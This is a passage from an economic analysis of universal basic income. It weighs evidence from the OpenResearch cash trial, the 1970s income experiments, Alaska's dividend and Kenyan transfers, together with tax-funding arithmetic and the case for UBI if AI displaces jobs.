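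Part of that gap arose because people took time to adjust. Burtless cites estimates that husbands took 2.4 years to reach 90% of their full response, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5 years. The promised length of the payments also mattered. At the same point after enrollment, husbands and wives in the five-year group had cut back on work more than those in the three-year group, but single mothers had not.

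The Seattle and Denver results make it more likely that the OpenResearch study understates the effect of a permanent payment. If its participants adjusted as slowly as the women in those experiments, the payments ended before the full response had appeared. It is therefore plausible that the difference is larger than the roughly 50% that the lottery studies implied.

They don't give a number to multiply by, however. Labor markets have changed greatly in fifty years, especially for married women, and these families also faced reduced payments when they earned more. Burtless also reports that the three-year families reacted more strongly to that reduction than the five-year families did, a distortion Metcalf had predicted. A three-year trial of a plan with a low guarantee and a steep reduction might even have overstated the long-run fall in work.

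#### Is OpenResearch a cleaner test?

Vivalt and colleagues consider their study an improvement on the 1970s experiments, mainly because their payments isolate the income effect. Recipients also had no financial reason to hide work from the researchers. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues also criticized the older experiments for errors in randomization, uneven attrition and participants who did not take part as intended. They consider their study an improvement on lottery research too, because they measured spending and saving directly.

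The OpenResearch researchers have a strong case when it comes to measuring the income effect. The 1970s researchers could separate it from the substitution effect only with statistical models, and they often assigned poorer families to less generous plans, which made the plans hard to compare. Even so, the results are similar. In the 1970s models, a 10% rise in income reduces hours worked by roughly 0.7% to 1.8%, compared with 1.6% in the OpenResearch study.

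A trial that isolates the income effect is not a realistic test of a national program. Widerquist, a philosopher who supports basic income, argues that taxes would have to fund such a program and would also change how much people gain from working. He regards a negative income tax as a clumsy but useful way to include that effect in a small trial.

#### How the public read the results

Widerquist thinks that politicians and journalists badly misread the 1970s experiments. Congress demanded early findings while it was debating President Nixon's welfare plan, then criticized them as premature. When the Seattle and Denver results came out during the debate over President Carter's plan, journalists reported only the claims that the payments reduced work and broke up marriages. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, himself a social scientist, called the effects of a guaranteed income "calamitous".

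Researchers disputed the finding on marriage, and an experiment in Manitoba, Canada, found fewer divorces among recipients. The OpenResearch authors found no effect on divorce.

According to Widerquist, many people also took a 5% to 8% fall in average hours to mean that 5% to 8% of breadwinners had stopped working. Others treated the figure as a forecast for the whole country, although the experiments had mostly enrolled people with low incomes, who were likely to reduce their work more. One simulation based on the Gary results predicted a national fall in work of 1.6%, compared with 4.5% in the experiment.

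Widerquist says most of the researchers found the results promising, but Burtless was less enthusiastic. In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families got about $2,700 a year more in payments than control families but earned almost $1,800 less, so their incomes rose by only $900. Burtless asked whether taxpayers would spend $3 to make a poor family $1 better off. Taken at face value, these families lost about 67 cents in earnings for each extra dollar they received, compared with 28 cents for OpenResearch households. However, about $700 of the $1,800 was an apparent fall in wives' earnings, most of which did not show up in the state records. Without that fall, the loss was about 40 cents per dollar, and part of that was a response to payments shrinking as earnings rose.

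## What changes when everyone is paid, or when jobs disappear

The 1,000 recipients in the OpenResearch study together got $1 million a month, but they were spread across 19 counties with millions of residents, including those that contain Dallas, Fort Worth and Chicago. Even a census tract that reached the researchers' cap on participants had about seven recipients among roughly 4,000 people, too few to make a shop hire someone, push up rents or leave employers short of workers.

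A payment to every adult could be large enough to change prices, wages, jobs and taxes. Economists call such changes general-equilibrium effects. The study's method would not detect them even if 1,000 recipients had been enough to cause them. It compares recipients with other people in the same places, so a rise in rents or wages would affect both groups and cancel out of the comparison. Vivalt and colleagues don't estimate these effects and write that measuring them would take additional work.

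### Jobs, wages and prices

Santens thinks the missing effects favor UBI, because when a whole community gets money, local businesses gain customers and hire more people, which makes jobs easier to find. He wants more "saturation" pilots, which pay everyone in a place. He suggests that one OpenResearch participant, who lived in a rural area with few jobs, might have found one if her neighbors had been paid too.

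The study shows that recipients would bring businesses a lot of extra spending. Surveys captured only about 30 cents of it for each extra dollar, but people forget to report many purchases. After correcting for this, Vivalt and colleagues think the true figure is probably between 59 and 75 cents.

Whether that spending creates jobs depends on where the money comes from. Donors paid for the OpenResearch transfers, so the recipients' neighbors didn't have to fund them. If a government taxes some residents to pay others, the taxpayers have less to spend, and total spending rises only to the extent that recipients spend more of the money than taxpayers would have. The effect also depends on whether businesses can produce more. In a slump they can hire people who are out of work, but when most people already have jobs, extra spending mainly raises prices.

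Wages might rise as well. If employment fell by four percentage points among low-paid workers across the country, as it did among recipients, employers would have to pay more to fill jobs. Higher pay would draw some people back to work, so employment could fall less nationally than it did in the trial. Employers could also raise prices or replace workers with machines.

A national payment would probably buy less than the trial's payments did, mainly because it could raise prices. For each extra dollar they received, recipients' households bought more but earned 28 cents less, which means they also produced less. If this happened across a whole country, prices would rise unless taxes reduced other people's spending.

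Rents are a particular concern because building homes takes years. A recipient with an extra $1,000 a month can outbid a neighbor for an apartment, but not if the neighbor has the same extra money. Recipients in the trial spent only $32 a month more on housing, about 3 cents of each extra dollar, which is somewhat reassuring. If people everywhere did the same, landlords would capture only a small part of the payments.

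### Who pays the tax

The study measured the benefit of the cash but not the cost of raising it. Santens tries to allow for this by imagining a 10% tax on earnings. The study's middle income group would then gain about $812 a month after tax instead of $1,000, and the highest income group about $687. The highest group had reduced its work the most, so he argues that the smaller net gain would mean a smaller fall in work.

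Santens's arithmetic is correct, but a 10% tax would not pay for the program. It would cover a $12,000 payment to every adult only if American adults earned $120,000 a year on average, and they earn far less. If they earned $50,000 on average, the tax would have to be 24%, on top of existing taxes, even if nobody worked less. The table shows how much people would gain or lose under each rate. The first two rows use the earnings that his figures imply.

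| Annual earnings | Net gain per month with a 10% tax | Net gain per month with a 24% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $22,560 | $812 | $549 |
| $37,560 | $687 | $249 |
| $50,000 | $583 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $167 | −$1,000 |

With the 24% tax, a person earning $50,000 has the same amount of money as before but keeps 24 cents less of each additional dollar they earn. Any change in how much they work comes from the substitution effect, which the OpenResearch study did not measure. People earning less than $50,000 have two reasons to work less, because they have more money than before and keep less of what they earn from an extra hour. People earning more than $50,000 are left with less money, which may lead them to work more, but they too keep less from each extra hour.

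Santens accepts that higher tax rates discourage work, but replies that a UBI would probably replace some existing benefits, so people who now lose benefits as they earn more would keep more of their pay. This is a good point about the poorest workers. Cutting those benefits would also help pay for the UBI, but some families would lose much of what they gained from it.

Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the government lost about 4 cents in tax revenue per dollar paid out. This counts only the taxes, mostly payroll taxes, that recipients stopped paying because they earned less. Vivalt and colleagues use the estimate to calculate the marginal value of public funds, which is what recipients gain for each dollar the program costs the government after changes in tax revenue. A dollar of benefit costs the government $1.04, so the value is about 96 cents per dollar, which they describe as close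 to one. But the calculation leaves out the work that other people would stop doing because of the taxes needed to fund the program. The loss would also be more than 4 cents per dollar in a universal program, because the government loses more tax revenue when better-paid people cut their hours.

Pethokoukis (2024), in *UBI Needs AGI to Make Sense*, quotes economist Kevin Corinth's estimate that paying every US adult $12,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion and raise federal spending by over 50%. In April 2026, Semafor quoted a commentary that put the cost of paying every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion a year. That would cover only about 308 million people, and paying the whole population of roughly 340 million would cost about $4.1 trillion.

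These gross figures overstate how much money would change hands. In the example above, the person earning $50,000 gets $12,000 and pays it all back in tax. But the tax rate must still be high enough to raise the gross amount, and that rate affects decisions about work even when a person's payment equals their tax.

### Evidence from places that paid everyone

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Santens imagines a trial that paid the dividend only to 1,000 people scattered around the state. They might have worked slightly less, and researchers could have wrongly concluded that paying everyone would reduce employment, because they would have missed the jobs created when nearly all residents have the dividend to spend.

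The main study of the dividend, by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the payments began. This comparison captures general-equilibrium effects because it treats the whole state as the recipient. Jones and Marinescu found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Employment did better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, as we would expect if local spending created jobs. Santens writes that overall employment went up, which this evidence doesn't support.

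The dividend is also too small to test the OpenResearch result closely. It was $1,606 in 2019, about a seventh of the extra $11,400 a year that OpenResearch recipients got. If the effect on work is proportional to the money, the OpenResearch result predicts a fall in employment of only about 0.6 percentage points in Alaska. New jobs may have offset that fall, or it may have been too small to detect. A family of four collected about $6,400, still only a little over half the OpenResearch amount. And because oil wealth pays for the dividend, the Alaska data can't be used to measure the effect of a tax to fund it.

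Other researchers disagree about Alaska. Corinth and Mayhew cite work by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn (2018), who estimated that a 10% rise in income from the state's dividend reduced work by as much as 1.5% among men and 1.8% among married women. Corinth and Mayhew calculate that the same rise in income reduced employment by 1.8% in the OpenResearch study. They also cite research on the Eastern Cherokee, whose members share a casino's profits. Those payments had no detectable effect on whether parents worked.

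Kenya provides stronger evidence that spending can help a local economy. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers chose villages at random and paid households in a larger share of villages in some areas than in others to measure effects on people who got nothing. The money amounted to more than 15% of the local economy. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, households that got no payment also spent more, and prices barely rose.

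Another Kenyan experiment pays every adult in some villages about 75 cents a day, in some cases for 12 years. In early results, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found no overall fall in work, though people moved from wage jobs to running their own businesses.

These results support Santens's claim that scattered trials can miss benefits, but they don't show that a UBI would multiply spending the same way in Texas. Rural Kenyan businesses may have had much more unused capacity, and a small amount of money can start a business there. Foreign donors paid for both programs, so the money was new to the local economy, whereas most of the money for a national UBI would come from the same economy that receives it.

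No country has run a tax-financed universal basic income (UBI), so economists have to model it. *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (Daruich and Fernández, 2024) models a US economy in which people choose how much to work, save, study and invest in their children's skills. In the model, a UBI funded by higher taxes helped many older adults but left later generations worse off. The higher taxes reduced the reward for learning skills, so people learned fewer.

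The conclusion depends on how strongly families in the model respond to taxes, and a trial cannot check that over generations. By including taxes and wages, which critics say the trial lacks, the model identifies a drawback that could not be observed in the OpenResearch trial or in Alaska. On present evidence, local job creation could offset some of the fall in work that OpenResearch found, but taxes large enough to fund $1,000 a month for everyone would probably reduce work further.

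### If AI removes the jobs

The trial took place while jobs were plentiful. Employment in the control group rose from 59% at the start to an average of 74% in the follow-up interviews. Recipients who worked less were therefore mostly turning down work they could have had.

If AI eliminated most jobs, recipients' decision to cut back on work would matter much less. Their lost earnings count as a cost because they reflect lost production. But when many people compete for each job, someone who gives one up makes room for somebody else, and total production hardly falls. Work incentives would still matter if AI removed some occupations but left others, such as nursing or home repair, short of staff.

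The amount of money then becomes the bigger problem. The study's payment of $12,000 a year was a quarter of the control group's average household income of $48,200. Households had 1.7 adults on average, so paying each adult would bring in about $20,400, or 42% of that income. This would soften the loss of one job, but most families would still be much poorer if every earner lost theirs.

The tax base would shrink too. With average earnings of $50,000, a $12,000 payment requires a 24% tax on earnings. If automation cut average earnings by a third, the rate would have to rise to 36%. In an economy with little paid work, most of the money would have to come from taxes on profits, land or the owners of AI systems, and the trial provides no evidence about how those taxes would work.

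Some of its findings are still useful:

- **Spending.** Recipients bought more of almost everything, with nearly half of the measured increase going to everyday goods and services. But the cash did not always make their finances more secure. According to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024), some recipients bought vehicles that then broke down and needed costly repairs.
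- **Well-being.** The improvements in mood and stress faded even though recipients could still choose to work. People who lose their jobs against their will may do worse, because they also lose the routine and status that came with the job. On the other hand, the cash would protect them from a much larger fall in income than most participants faced.
- **Retraining.** Santens quotes OpenResearch's 2024 finding that recipients were 3.3 percentage points more likely to study or train in the final year. In the 2026 paper, the overall effect on education and training is positive but not statistically significant. Cash alone therefore seems unlikely to retrain large numbers of people, although workers whose occupation had disappeared would have more reason to try.
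- **Moving.** About 12% of control households moved to a different local labor market, and the payments raised this by 1.8 percentage points. That could help if AI destroyed jobs in some regions and created them in others.

### What this means for AI policy

The researchers have drawn no conclusions about AI from their results, despite Sam Altman's interest in it. The conclusion of their 2026 paper discusses poverty, work and free time, not automation. They say their claim about how much people value leisure applies only to "the kind of work available to our sample".

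Corinth and Mayhew (2026) are equally cautious. They write that even pilots run in normal times might not predict what would happen after AI had "vastly changed the labor market". The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* (2026) uses their review to argue against UBI as a response to AI, on the grounds that the pilots did little for employment, but ignores this warning. A program that fails to raise employment now may still be worthwhile if jobs disappear, because its purpose would then be to replace wages.

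James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy for the American Enterprise Institute, argued in August 2024 that the OpenResearch results were too weak to justify replacing the existing welfare system. He thought the case for a UBI would be strongest if machines matched or exceeded people at both mental and physical work. If AI reduced employment but left many jobs for humans, he would prefer large earnings subsidies, so that even badly paid work provided a decent income.

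Some evidence supports his alternative. Vivalt and colleagues compare their results with Paycheck Plus, a program that gave low-paid workers without dependent children a larger tax credit. In New York, the program raised employment by two to three percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta, the rise was about one point and could have been due to chance. Earnings did not rise significantly in either city. An earnings subsidy therefore seems better than unconditional cash at keeping people in work, but it gives nothing to people who cannot find a job.

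The commentary quoted by Semafor weighs the trial results against the cost and calls it "fruitless" to debate such an expensive program before mass unemployment arrives. That is a reason not to start paying $3.7 trillion a year now, but a weaker reason not to plan, since a government would need time to design the taxes and test the payments.

The journalist Oshan Jarow (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Artificial intelligence isn't a good argument for basic income*, a Vox article published when the first results came out. He supports basic income as a way to reduce poverty but wants advocates to stop linking it to AI. He argues that support for a policy built on predicted unemployment will collapse if the unemployment never comes, and that $12,000 a year will be far too little if it does. He cites an estimate that a family of four needs about $104,000 a year to live on, while $12,000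 for each member, including the children, would provide $48,000.

Jarow's arithmetic is stronger than his other claim, that solid evidence already supports cash as a remedy for poverty. He made that claim when the study's estimate of the fall in employment was half what it is now.

The debate about AI now includes proposals that go beyond $1,000 a month. Mureithi (2026) summarizes a news report that discusses some of them alongside the OpenResearch findings. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* was written for the Basic Income Earth Network, an advocacy group, in November 2026. Elon Musk wants a government-funded "Universal High Income", and Altman wants people to own a share of what AI produces. The futurist Martin Ford argues that if wages no longer give people money to spend, they will need to get it another way, or businesses will run out of customers.

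Jarow describes an earlier version of Altman's plan, in which taxes on AI companies and land would go into a fund that every citizen owned. It would pay dividends that rose and fell with the fund's value. Alaska's dividend is the nearest existing model. OpenResearch recipients could count on the same $1,000 every month for three years, so their behavior is a poor guide to how people would live on a payment that might shrink whenever AI companies had a bad year.
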